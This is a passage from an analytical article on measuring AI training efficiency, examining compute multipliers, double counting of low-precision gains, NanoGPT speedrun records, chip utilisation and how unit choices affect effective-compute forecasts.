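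Amodei's wording doesn't make clear whether the factor of 4 includes cheaper chips. It could be the rate of algorithmic progress after a speed-up, or the combined effect of everything that lowers the cost. He later calls it a "cost curve decrease" and uses it to judge whether DeepSeek-V3's training cost was in line with the trend. Cheaper chips would also affect that cost, which favours the broader reading. If the 4 includes hardware growth of 1.3 times a year, a factor of about 3.1 remains for everything else, close to the 2.8 of Ho and colleagues.

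Byrnes finds it hard to believe that efficiency improves 4 times a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, amount to less than a factor of 10. Better data and methods for handling long texts may explain some of the difference, but he suspects that some also comes from double-counting, and he gives two hypothetical examples.

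In one example, a company runs its chips at 60% utilisation and then buys more of them. Communication between the chips becomes harder and utilisation drops to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record the recovery as a compute multiplier of 1.5. If the company doubled its chips, its physical computation also doubled, but a forecaster who multiplied the growth in chips by the compute multiplier would get a factor of 3. The engineering was valuable, because without it the new chips would have added only a third to the company's computation, but the doubling already includes its effect.

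In the other example, a new chip supports a lower-precision format and engineers adapt the training method to it. The price of training falls by a factor of 1.3, a number Byrnes made up for illustration. The company may credit its engineers with this gain, while an outsider sees a chip with more peak operations per dollar. Multiplying the engineers' gain by the chip's gain counts the same improvement twice, which is the error in the FP8 table.

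A comment on Byrnes's post supports the utilisation example. It lists the utilisation of five training set-ups from 2019 to 2025, ranging from 30% for Megatron-LM on a single chip to 55% for MegaScale on 12,000 chips. The AI model Claude wrote most of the comment, with many corrections by the commenter, but the comment's figure of 46% for PaLM agrees with Google's. If utilisation changed by less than a factor of 2 in six years, it can't have contributed much to the growth in effective compute, however much work it took to maintain. Byrnes, who had originally allowed for a gain of up to 20 times from hardware-specific optimisation, revised his post in response.

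Other replies weaken the charge. One commenter pointed out that Amodei gives 4 as today's yearly rate, not the average over seven years. If the combined rate rose steadily from 2.2 (1.68 times 1.3 for hardware) to 4, the total over seven years would be about 2,000 instead of 16,000. Dividing by a sixfold improvement in hardware would leave about 300. Byrnes considers totals much below 3,000 too charitable to Amodei. Amodei also writes that companies occasionally find multipliers of about 10, and three of those would already give 1,000.

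A total of a few hundred is not far from Byrnes's breakdown for nanochat. He estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, and guesses that hardware contributed a factor of 6, data 8, learning algorithms 5 and optimisation for the hardware 2.5. Without hardware, his factors multiply to 100. The roughly threefold difference could come from double counting, but it could equally come from the rough guesses on both sides, or from gains being larger in large models than in models the size of GPT-2.

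The commenters also disagreed about what belongs in a compute multiplier. Some include better training data, which would make a high rate easier to explain. Byrnes thinks Amodei's description does not sound like it covers data. Another commenter argued that hardware progress and optimisation are hard to separate, because using a new chip's features is itself an optimisation. That makes it difficult to say whether the gain from FP8 is hardware progress or optimisation, but a forecaster does not need to decide this to get the total right, as long as they count the gain only once.

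Amodei's multipliers include gains from running a model more efficiently, so they are not comparable with the operation counts of Hernandez and Brown. He does not multiply the 4 by growth in hardware, so his text is not evidence of double counting, but anyone who does multiply them risks it. On the broader reading, the 4 already combines peak operations per dollar, utilisation and the compute multiplier, so a forecaster should multiply it only by growth in spending. Also multiplying by hardware growth of 1.3 times a year would overstate effective compute by a factor of 3.7 after five years. On the narrower reading, the forecaster should multiply by hardware growth too, but only from a series that excludes gains from low precision, and with utilisation held constant.

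## Do operation counts and wall-clock times move together?

An operation count is a good guide to speed if running time falls in proportion to the count. The two nearly match in the NanoGPT speedrun, the best direct test so far. The record time fell by a factor of about 31 between May 2024 and March 2026, and fewer operations account for a factor of about 28. The match is looser over longer periods, and it can fail altogether for changes to a network's shape.

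### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimiser, the number format and the low-level code, but not the dataset. The baseline run, in Karpathy's training program llm.c, took 45 minutes. A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92.

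METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes. The record fell unevenly. It had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). In June, Wang (2026) gave the previous best as 79.7 seconds and noted a new claim of 77.34 seconds.

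Times this short depend on the machine. The record program took about 81.8 seconds in the official timing and 85.9 on rented H100s, although the operations were the same. That difference of about 4 seconds, or 5%, is several times larger than the 0.6 seconds by which djdumpling's entry beat the record. Random variation can also look like progress. METR (2026) let AI agents try to improve a record run, and the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR timed their final programs again.

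### How much of the gain came from fewer operations

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used the AI systems Claude and Codex to estimate the training tokens and operations of each record run, then compared the fall in operations with the fall in wall-clock time. Apart from the reduction in operations, all other changes, including lower precision and better use of the chips, made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest. Because the rules hold the model's size nearly constant, most of the fall in operations must come from training on fewer tokens.

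The factor of 1.1 is the quotient of two much larger numbers, so a 10% error in the operation counts could erase the gain or double it. Such an error is possible because settings don't always match what a program does. METR describes a setting for how far back attention looks, which the compiled program silently ignored for months until an AI system noticed. Anyone who counted operations from the settings would have miscounted those for attention. But the estimates would have to be wrong several-fold to overturn the main result, and a rough check suggests that they aren't. Gundlach writes that Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 needed fewer than 10 billion tokens. With 10 billion, the llm.c baseline would have performed about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in its 45 minutes, a utilisation of 35%. Even perfect utilisation would have made it only 2.9 times as fast in BF16, so most of a 31-fold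 speedup had to come from something other than better utilisation.

Gundlach says so little was left to gain also because the llm.c baseline was already well-optimised software, with fused kernels and FlashAttention. An unoptimised baseline would have left more room for engineering gains.

The 1.1 is also a net figure. Many records came from faster code. One entrant upgraded PyTorch, another adopted a newer version of FlashAttention, and several wrote fused kernels. The twelfth record switched to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for efficient attention patterns, and was 30% faster. Some of that gain may have come from skipping operations, but if even half of it came from faster execution, that half would exceed the contest's total of 1.1. Other changes must then have made the program perform fewer operations per second. A new architecture can do that by adding slow steps, and shorter training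 can do it because fixed costs then take up more of the run.

On the 350-million-parameter track, Gundlach found a larger gap between operation counts and wall-clock time, though he still considers operation counts a good proxy. That comparison starts from a later, faster baseline because the first record on the track did not include token or operation counts.

The annual rate of this progress depends on the period over which it is assumed to have happened. A 31-fold gain over the 22 months of METR's count is about 6.5 times a year. Gundlach treats the baseline as a stand-in for the methods of 2019 and spreads the fall in operations over seven years, which gives 1.61 times a year. METR's classification of the records supports the longer period, because techniques that entrants imported from existing papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 and adaptations of existing work 3.0, while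 ideas invented in the contest contributed 1.6.

### Training GPT-2 in 2019 and 2024

To see whether engineering had contributed more before the contest began, Gundlach compared the cost of training GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, in 2019 with that of Karpathy's replication in 2024. He starts from 50,000 dollars in 2019 and 672 dollars in 2024. By his prices and peak speeds, a dollar bought 11 times as many operations in 2024, and the replication needed about a third as many. What remains is

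**50,000 / (672 × 11 × 3) ≈ 2.25**

which he attributes to better utilisation and other gains that operation counts miss. His main text rounds the hardware factor to 10, and with that value the remainder is 2.5.

The hardware factor is probably too high. Gundlach uses 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which is its peak in FP8, or in BF16 with sparsity. If the replication ran in ordinary BF16, the right peak is 990 trillion. The hardware factor then falls to 5.5, and the remainder doubles to about 4.5.

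Gundlach warns that the prices and the amount of training in 2019 could easily be off by a factor of four, so the remainder could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large. A factor of four in either direction puts the corrected value between 1.1 and 18. Calculating each run's utilisation helps narrow this range, because some utilisation values are more plausible than others.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for 2019, which are 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at 8 dollars an hour each. The third point is the nanochat record of January 2026, which took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations and 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify. The table assumes 100 billion training tokens in 2019, 30 billion in 2024 and peak BF16 throughput for the H100s.

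| | GPT-2 XL, 2019 | Replication, 2024 | nanochat, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, dollars | 43,000 | 672 | 73 |
| Operations | 9 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Peak operations per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilisation | 11% | 39% | 50% |

Between 2019 and 2024, utilisation rose 3.5-fold, about as much as operations fell. This factor is lower than 4.5 because the calculation starts from 43,000 dollars and a slightly larger fall in operations. Between 2024 and 2026, operations fell 6.2-fold, while utilisation rose only 1.3-fold. Chip time on H100s fell eightfold over those roughly 18 months, so the fall in operations again explains most of the gain when the starting software is already well optimised. The targets differ slightly, as the 2024 run matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, and the 2026 run beat GPT-2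 XL's CORE score.

The 2019 column is the weakest, because OpenAI did not publish how many times GPT-2 passed through its training data. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, the number Karpathy quotes. Epoch AI considers 12 the most likely but puts the average of the plausible values at around 20. Gundlach rejects 20 because it would make the remainder less than 1, which would mean engineers had become worse at using their chips. That objection depends on using the FP8 peak. With the BF16 peak, 20 passes imply a utilisation of about 24% in 2019, close to the 21% that Google lists for GPT-3, and a 1.6-fold gain by 2024.

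It is also unclear whether the 2019 run used 32 TPU v3 chips or 32 devices, each of which holds four chips. Karpathy writes of "chips", but the price of 8 dollars and Gundlach's peak of 420 trillion operations per second are for a device. If OpenAI had used only 32 chips, the run would have cost a quarter as much and had a utilisation of 44%, and there would have been no gain in utilisation by 2024. But 44% would be more than twice GPT-3's figure, so 32 devices seems more likely. A gain of between 1.6 and 3.5 is therefore a reasonable estimate for these five years.

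### A larger estimate from fixed hardware

METR cites a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill, who finds that training to GPT-2's quality on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019. Gundlach's comparable figure is a 75-fold fall in cost. The two agree that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing Whitfill's 707 by that range leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for faster execution. Gundlach describes the other gains in Whitfill's work as substantial but smaller than the gains from needing fewer operations, which fits this range.

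The gap between a factor of about 20 and Gundlach's 2.25 probably arises because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. Whitfill's total includes the gain from BF16 arithmetic, which an H100's matrix units run 15 times as fast as its general-purpose units run 32-bit arithmetic. Old software therefore looks very slow on a new chip. Gundlach compares the actual machines of 2019 and 2024, and the TPU v3 already had 16-bit matrix units, so his hardware factor accounts for most of this difference.

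Either way, most of the extra speed came before the speedrun began. The speedrun accounts for a factor of 31 in the 707-fold speedup, so the llm.c baseline was already about 23 times faster than the 2019 methods. Faster execution contributed a factor of only 1.1 during the speedrun, based on Gundlach's operation counts.

### Utilisation of large training runs

The published utilisation of large runs has risen slowly, from 21% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 55% for MegaScale, which used 12,000 chips. This is a 2.6-fold increase, while the computation in the largest runs grew far more. The published figures are also skewed towards well-run jobs, since the average on NVIDIA's internal clusters was only about 20%.

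Keeping utilisation steady can take a lot of engineering work. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives the example of a company whose utilisation falls when it buys more chips, and whose engineers then restore it. He notes that an outsider would credit the entire gain to computing power and none of it to algorithmic progress.

Faster chips also lower utilisation, and Amdahl's law shows how much further speedup it can take to restore it. Suppose a job's matrix multiplications run at peak speed and take 40% of its running time, so its utilisation is 40%. Its chips are then replaced with ones whose peak speed is 2.5 times as high, roughly the step from the H100 to the GB200. If nothing else gets faster, the multiplications take 16% of the old running time, the other 60% remains, and the job runs 1.3 times as fast, with utilisation down to 21%. To keep utilisation at 40%,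 the job has to run 2.5 times as fast, so faster memory, faster links and better software must together speed it up by another factor of 1.9. Neither operation counts nor year-to-year comparisons of utilisation include this further speedup.

Gundlach offers a related reason why companies invest in this engineering even though it saves so little in the speedrun. Much of it makes larger models possible. A 124-million-parameter model fits easily on one chip, so a contest at that size can't measure the value of software that spreads a model over thousands of chips.

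Idle chips cost developers money but add nothing to the operation count. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* therefore divides progress into hardware resources and efficiency, with a separate factor for hardware efficiency that covers idle time and the number format.

### Equal operation counts, unequal times

The clearest failures of operation counts come from tests of single layers. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an older study of convolutional layers, which process images by sliding small filters across them. The number of operations in such a layer is

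**operations = 2 × K² × (input channels) × (output channels) × width × height**

where K is the width of the filter and a channel is one of the values stored for each position in the image. A researcher can enlarge the filter and shrink the image in proportion, which leaves the count unchanged. Barba Roque and Cruz did this on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for personal computers, and averaged the time over 2,000 runs of each layer.

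Although the number of operations stayed constant, the time rose roughly with the square of the filter width, because the chip can work on many positions in parallel more easily than on the parts of one filter. The trend also had breaks. With 150 channels, the time suddenly fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the filter was wider than 19. Above that width, the 150-channel layer was faster than one with 100 channels, which needs fewer than half as many operations.

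Small changes in size could have large effects too. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of 4 ran 17% to 20% faster than their neighbours. In another test with images 100 pixels high, the time jumped when the width reached 164, 246, 328 and 492. Images of these widths have 16,400, 24,600, 32,800 and 49,200 positions, each just above a multiple of 8,192. The card has 16,384 arithmetic cores, exactly twice 8,192, so the chip probably processes the positions in rounds of 8,192. A few leftover positions would then need another round, which would take about as long as a full one. Barba Roque and Cruz themselves suggest several possible causes, including the way the chip divides work into tiles, the size of its caches, and the software's choice among different convolution programs.

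The original study proposed a formula to correct the operation count for these effects. It multiplies the count by a factor that falls as the image grows, with parameters fitted to each chip. On the RTX 4090 it worked well in one test, where the errors were 2% to 13% of the measured range, but in most of the others it underestimated the time, with errors of up to 82%. The formula ignores the number of channels, which mattered a lot. The replication can't fully separate the effect of the newer chip from that of missing details, because the original study did not publish its timing code or the data behind its fit.

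These tests timed forward passes through one layer, most of which took about a millisecond or less. In a whole network, some of the irregularities would average out, and designers can choose sizes that suit the chip. But the tests show that operation counts and time move together only while the shape of the work stays about the same.

### Savings that disappear in a speedrun

A history of records contains only changes that reduced the time. If an entrant removes a tenth of the operations and the run takes as long as before, the attempt sets no record and doesn't appear in Gundlach's data. Some of the agreement he found between operation counts and times is therefore a result of the contest's rules. The records can show that the successful speedups came mostly from fewer operations, but not how often removing operations makes a run faster.

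djdumpling's account includes the failures. Two classmates and the author tried a couple of dozen ideas on the record program, and in five cases the cost of compiling the program again, or of slower kernels, cancelled the savings per step. One idea was to train on short sequences at first, since the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The calculation promised a saving of about 3 seconds, and individual steps did become faster. But PyTorch recompiled the program each time the length changed, which took longer in total than the shorter sequences saved. In a training run of several weeks, a few recompilations would hardly matter, so this failure says more about 80-second runs than about large models.

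Another change replaced a simple function between the matrix multiplications with one that needs exponentials. It made the run almost 10% slower, even after three attempts to write a faster kernel. Such functions account for a tiny share of a model's operations, so the count would hardly have changed.

The idea that did set a record shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It subtracts from the output of attention the part that the model already has, with a learned strength for each attention unit. This improved the loss enough to end training 30 steps early. djdumpling timed it on eight H200s:

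| | Steps | Time, seconds | Reaches the target loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record program | 1,480 | 80.40 | Yes |
| 30 fewer steps, no other change | 1,450 | 78.76 | No |
| 30 fewer steps and the new correction | 1,450 | 79.85 | Yes |

Removing 30 steps cut both the work and the time by 2.0%. The correction then added back two-thirds of the time saved, although it adds only a few operations per value in six layers, well under 0.1% of the model's arithmetic. Most of that added time is probably memory traffic, as with normalisation. This record's gain is therefore 2.0% measured in operations but only 0.7% in time.

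Counting steps has the same weakness. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a track of the contest in which entrants mainly change the optimiser and are scored by the number of training steps. AI agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This saves 2% of the time only if each step takes no longer with the new optimiser. AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, scores optimisers by time, so taking fewer steps doesn't help if each step takes proportionally longer.

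### Shorter training and cheaper steps

In the cases where operations and time move together, the change shortens training and leaves each step much as it was. Each step involves arithmetic, memory traffic, communication and fixed overhead. Removing steps reduces all of these by the same proportion, which is why 2.0% fewer steps took 2.0% less time. Better optimisers and better training data usually work this way. So did most of the speedrun's gains, since the number of tokens had to fall by a large factor while the model's size hardly changed.

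The ratio of operations to wall-clock time changes when a method reduces the operations within a step, for example by using smaller images, shorter sequences or narrower layers. The method reduces arithmetic but may not reduce memory traffic, communication or fixed overheads, in which case utilisation falls. At worst, as in djdumpling's tests, the method adds more time than it saves.

Mixture-of-experts models are the most important example at large scale. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 18 times fewer operations than a dense model of the same size. But the chips have to exchange tokens in every expert layer. According to an NVIDIA post on its GB300 systems, the resulting delays can become too long to overlap fully with arithmetic, and adding chips then stops raising throughput.

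NVIDIA reports training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each GB300. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that is about 7,400 tokens per second, or somewhat fewer if the figure includes attention. In the tests by PyTorch and Nebius, a B200 processed 918 tokens per second on the same model, although the chip's peak 16-bit speed is only about 10% lower than the GB300's. NVIDIA credits its result to fast links between 72 chips, faster networking between those groups, and software designed for the hardware. The two tests may differ in sequence length, number format and other settings, and NVIDIA was measuring its own product. But a token takes about the same number of operations in either test, so an operation count would reflect almost none of the roughly sevenfold difference in speed.

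## Should forecasts use measured time or operation counts?

A forecast of when a training run will finish, or what it will cost, needs measured time. Trends over many years are easier to measure in operations because chips change. Either unit can give the right effective compute if the forecaster measures the compute multiplier and the physical computation in matching units.

### The case for measured time

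Developers pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the arithmetic units are busy. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Lu (2025) makes a related criticism of scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the computation used to train it. These laws assume a fixed budget of operations and leave out how long the chips take to perform them. Lu argues that without continuing efficiency gains, advanced performance could require millennia of training or unrealistically large numbers of chips.

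Measured time also reflects only the speed a chip delivers. FP8 doubles the H100's peak throughput but usually makes training only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Timing the run keeps a forecaster from overstating that gain as a factor of 2.

Some improvements, such as FlashAttention and multi-query attention, save time or memory without reducing the number of operations. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) estimates that multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 in training, which means no gain. Multi-query attention still became important as models grew and memory ran short. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original transformer would have needed so much memory for very long texts that utilisation would have fallen to almost zero.

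The best reply is that operation counts don't overstate the gain from low precision, because switching to FP8 leaves the count unchanged. The error comes from doubling peak throughput while assuming that utilisation stays the same. A forecaster who counts operations and measures utilisation can calculate running time exactly, and FlashAttention's gain then appears as higher utilisation.

This reply works less well for methods that make a run possible at all. If the old method runs out of memory, it has no running time to compare with the new method's, so a ratio of times is no more useful than a ratio of operations.

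Measured time also has a weakness, because it describes one program on one kind of chip. NVIDIA's and PyTorch's speeds for DeepSeek-V3 differ roughly sevenfold, which shows how much the set-up matters. A multiplier based on either measurement might not hold for another developer.

### The case for operation counts

Operation counts don't depend on the chip or on how well someone programmed it. Researchers can also work them out from old papers, as Ho and colleagues did, without retraining every model on a common chip.

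Start-up time also distorts short timings. Gundlach points out that NanoGPT speedrun times include loading data and preparing the low-level code. He expects these steps to matter more as the runs get shorter, so he recommends measuring operations and training tokens in future. If start-up takes 5 seconds, for example, it makes up 0.2% of a 45-minute run but 6% of an 80-second one. Halving the training work in the 80-second run would then reduce its time to 42.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.88 instead of 2.

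Start-up time matters, however, to a developer who runs thousands of short experiments. Leaving it out makes the result easier to apply to long runs but less accurate for short ones.

A stronger objection is that nobody outside the company may know the operation count of a recent model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists missing training-compute figures as a main reason estimates of progress are so uncertain. Estimating the operation count from chip-hours requires a guess for utilisation. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* says utilisation is typically 35% to 50% for well-optimised jobs but can be as low as 10% to 20% for others. A bad guess could therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of up to 5. In such cases, the chip-hours are more reliable than the operation count calculated from them.

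The two measures can also agree well. In Josephson's comparison of final training runs, Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11.1 times the 2.79 million that DeepSeek-V3 took on H800s. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio of their operation counts is close to the ratio of their active parameters, 405 billion to 37 billion, or 10.9.

DeepSeek's chips therefore completed operations at almost the same rate as Meta's, even though DeepSeek used FP8. The gain from FP8 must have been offset by other delays, such as sending tokens between chips over the H800's slower links. An analyst who used the FP8 peak for DeepSeek and the BF16 peak for Llama, with the same utilisation for both, would have overestimated DeepSeek's operations relative to Llama's by about a factor of two.

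### Matching the multiplier to the computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model that shows why the units have to match. They forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. Their starting equation is

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

C is the training computation in operations, A is the compute multiplier, and the function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. Since C is in operations, A must also compare operations. If A compares running times instead, C must be in hours on the chip used for the timing.

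The training run from the start shows what happens otherwise. The new method needed 1.5 times fewer operations and finished 1.93 times sooner on the same 1,000 H100s. If the developer now runs each method for 37.4 hours, the old one performs 6.0 × 10²² operations and the new one performs 7.7 × 10²², because FP8 makes the chips 1.29 times as fast. The table shows the new run's effective compute for each combination of units.

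| | Computation in operations performed (7.7 × 10²²) | Computation in chip-hours, converted at the old speed (6.0 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from operations (1.5) | 1.16 × 10²³, correct | 0.90 × 10²³, too low |
| Multiplier from running times (1.93) | 1.49 × 10²³, too high | 1.16 × 10²³, correct |

Mixing the units counts the faster execution twice or not at all.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate C for OpenAI by converting its spending into operations. They acknowledge that this requires guessing which chips OpenAI used, their prices and their utilisation. Any mistake about precision would enter their model at this step.

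The choice of unit also affects the other half of their model, which makes algorithmic progress depend on the computation E that developers spend on experiments. In the long run,

**growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E**

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If better code makes the same chips 1.3 times as fast, both C and E rise by 1.3. With λ / β equal to 1, the extra experiments eventually raise A by another factor of 1.3, so effective compute rises by 1.3², or 1.69. A forecaster who works in chip-hours and enters the 1.3 only in A would miss the second factor. They would have to apply the speedup to experiments as well, assuming that the experiments speed up as much as the large runs.

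### What current forecasting models use

Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Under this definition, a switch to FP8 that leaves quality unchanged is not software progress, because it only allows the developer to perform more operations.

Josephson's article, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, is less consistent. It defines the compute-equivalent gain in the usual way but reports a combined gain of about 3.5 for three improvements, including FlashAttention. Any gain from FlashAttention must have been in time, not operations. If a forecaster's utilisation figure already reflects FlashAttention, multiplying by the full 3.5 would count FlashAttention's gain twice.

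*GATE* measures hardware efficiency in operations per year per dollar and software efficiency in effective operations per operation. The cost of a unit of effective compute is 1 divided by their product. The formula has no separate factor for utilisation, and *GATE*'s starting value assumes that an H100 runs at its 16-bit peak all year. At 40% utilisation, this assumption overstates the computation by a factor of 2.5, before accounting for any change in precision.

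*GATE* also applies software improvements to all existing chips, but hardware improvements only to new ones. FP8 fits neither category because it speeds up existing chips, but only those with FP8 circuits. Suppose half of a company's computation comes from H100s and half from older chips without these circuits. If switching to FP8 makes the H100s 1.3 times as fast, total computation rises by a factor of 1.15. Entering this as software progress of 1.3 overstates the gain, while entering it as hardware progress omits the gain on H100s already installed.

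The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. In an August 2026 update, the group explains that software efficiency has to be measured by the training computation needed for equal capability, which matches Epoch AI's definition. But it also calls the idea that a single number, training computation, determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, by default instead of effective compute.

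Changes in how developers train models may be one reason for this doubt. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating answers is limited mainly by memory, so an hour of it can involve far fewer operations than an hour of ordinary training. This stage therefore makes up a smaller share of the computation when measured in operations than in chip-hours. Neither measure shows which share better reflects the stage's effect on capability.

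A forecast that counts chips instead of operations does not necessarily measure time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, adds up computing capacity in "H100-equivalents" and assumes that chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year. It compares chips by operations per second, so an H100-equivalent is a unit of peak throughput. 100 B200s would equal 227 H200s by peak throughput, but only 168 at the speeds in SemiAnalysis's FP8 inference test.

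### How large is the error?

If a forecaster enters a factor of 2 for FP8 and the delivered speedup was 1.3, effective compute is too high by 2 / 1.3, or 1.54. The forecast then reaches any given level too early by

**time error = 12 months × ln(overstatement) / ln(yearly growth factor)**

At a growth rate of 3 times a year, a factor of 1.54 equals 4.7 months of growth. The next table shows the formula's results for other mistakes and growth rates.

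| Mistake | Error in effective compute | Growth of 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 entered as 2, delivered 1.3 | 1.54 times too high | 4.7 months early | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| NVFP4 entered as 4, delivered 1.59 | 2.5 times too high | 10.1 months early | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| FP8 entered as 2 in hardware and 2 in algorithms | 3.1 times too high | 12.3 months early | 5.9 | 4.0 |
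| FP8's delivered 1.3 left out | 1.3 times too low | 2.9 months late | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The higher growth rates may be closer to current conditions. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that software progress alone cuts the training computation needed by a factor of about 10 each year. If physical computation also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 30-fold annually, and the FP8 mistake would equal only a month and a half of growth.

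This error, a factor of 1.54, is much smaller than Ho's uncertainty. His 80% interval for software progress runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and the published estimates he reviews have error bars reaching from 1.1 to 300. But the factor of 1.54 is much easier to correct, because that requires only timing the same run in two formats.

An error in the growth rate does more harm than an error in the level because it grows with the length of the forecast. The 4.7-month error from the level stays the same whether the forecast covers two years or twenty. If the FP8 switch instead happened during the five years from which the forecaster calculated the trend, the factor of 1.54 adds 9% a year, and true growth of 3 times a year appears as 3.27 times. The forecaster then expects effective compute to reach 1,000 times its present level in 5.8 years instead of 6.3, which is 5.5 months too early. For a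 millionfold increase, the error is 11 months.

Some developers fit their models to observed capabilities, which automatically corrects part of the error. The AI Futures Project sets its model so that current effective compute corresponds to the current ECI score, 161 in August 2026, and current growth in effective compute corresponds to 15 points a year. If the model's estimates of effective compute are 1.54 times too high both now and in the future, the predicted scores don't change.

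This protection is weaker when a forecaster asks what would happen if computation grew more slowly, as Whitfill and colleagues do. They use a simple proportion:

**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)**

Suppose OpenAI's computation doubled twice a year from 2018 to 2025 and will double once a year in future. Time horizons should then grow at half their old rate. If the precision mistake affects the historical figures, past growth in computation appears to be 2.09 doublings a year, and the predicted growth rate of time horizons is 48% of the old one instead of 50%. If the forecaster also extrapolates the inflated trend in operations per dollar, as Whitfill and colleagues' method would, future growth in computation becomes 1.09 doublings a year and the predicted rate for time horizons is 52% of the old one. The first prediction is only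 about 4% too low, and the second only about 4% too high.

### Do these gains have a ceiling?

Steve Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better use of hardware can't keep producing exponential gains, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and each number takes at least 1 bit to store. He guesses that engineers could make a fixed training set-up 20 times faster if the first version of the program was careless, and perhaps 3 times faster if they had already made the easy improvements.

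Higher utilisation and smaller number formats can provide only limited speedups. A BF16 job at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times as fast without changing its format or its number of operations. Going from 16 bits to 1 takes four halvings, which would multiply the speed by 16 if each doubled it. Together these give a factor of 40. Effective compute that triples every year would pass that in 3.4 years. These limits therefore rule out decades of progress from these sources, but they don't by themselves rule out a large contribution to a five-year forecast.

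The measured gains make a large contribution less likely. Going from 16 to 4 bits made training 1.59 times as fast in NVIDIA's test, rather than 4 times, and the resulting model was slightly worse. Based on the implied shares calculated earlier, even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would make typical training runs only about 2 times as fast, or 3.2 times for Llama 3.1 405B.

A new chip can gain more than a factor of 2 from each halving of precision, so the 1-bit floor does not strictly limit how fast future chips can be. Rubin's 8-bit peak is 4.4 times its 16-bit peak, and if energy per operation scales with the square of the bit width, as in *GATE*, a 1-bit operation would need 1/256 as much energy as a 16-bit one. But these are hardware gains and belong in the hardware trend.

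Byrnes's argument matters most for extrapolating peak throughput. Of the nearly 18-fold rise from the H100 to Rubin, a factor of 4.4 came from using fewer bits and giving small formats more of the chip. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice more. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that developers will keep finding smaller formats that work, or that chip designers will find an equally large gain elsewhere.

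### One program that became 52 times faster

A large measured speedup on one program is weak evidence of a company's compute multiplier. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to make a given training program run faster, and in April 2026 it reported a speedup of about 52 times. If effective compute grows 3 times a year, a company-wide multiplier of 52 would equal 3.6 years of progress.

The 52-fold speedup doesn't transfer to large training runs because of the program's starting point. If the faster program performs the same operations in the same number format, the original used at most 1/52, or 1.9%, of the chip's peak throughput. Large training runs usually use 20% to 50% of peak throughput, so similar work could make them at most 2 to 5 times as fast. If the speedup came partly from performing fewer operations or using a smaller format, the original could have used more of the peak.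 But those changes might not carry over to a large run either, since a company's training code probably already includes the obvious ones.

Estimates of AI's effect on Anthropic as a whole are far lower. The AI Futures Project cites an internal survey from April 2026 in which employees estimated that AI made their coding 4 times as fast on average, though the Project suspects they overestimated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

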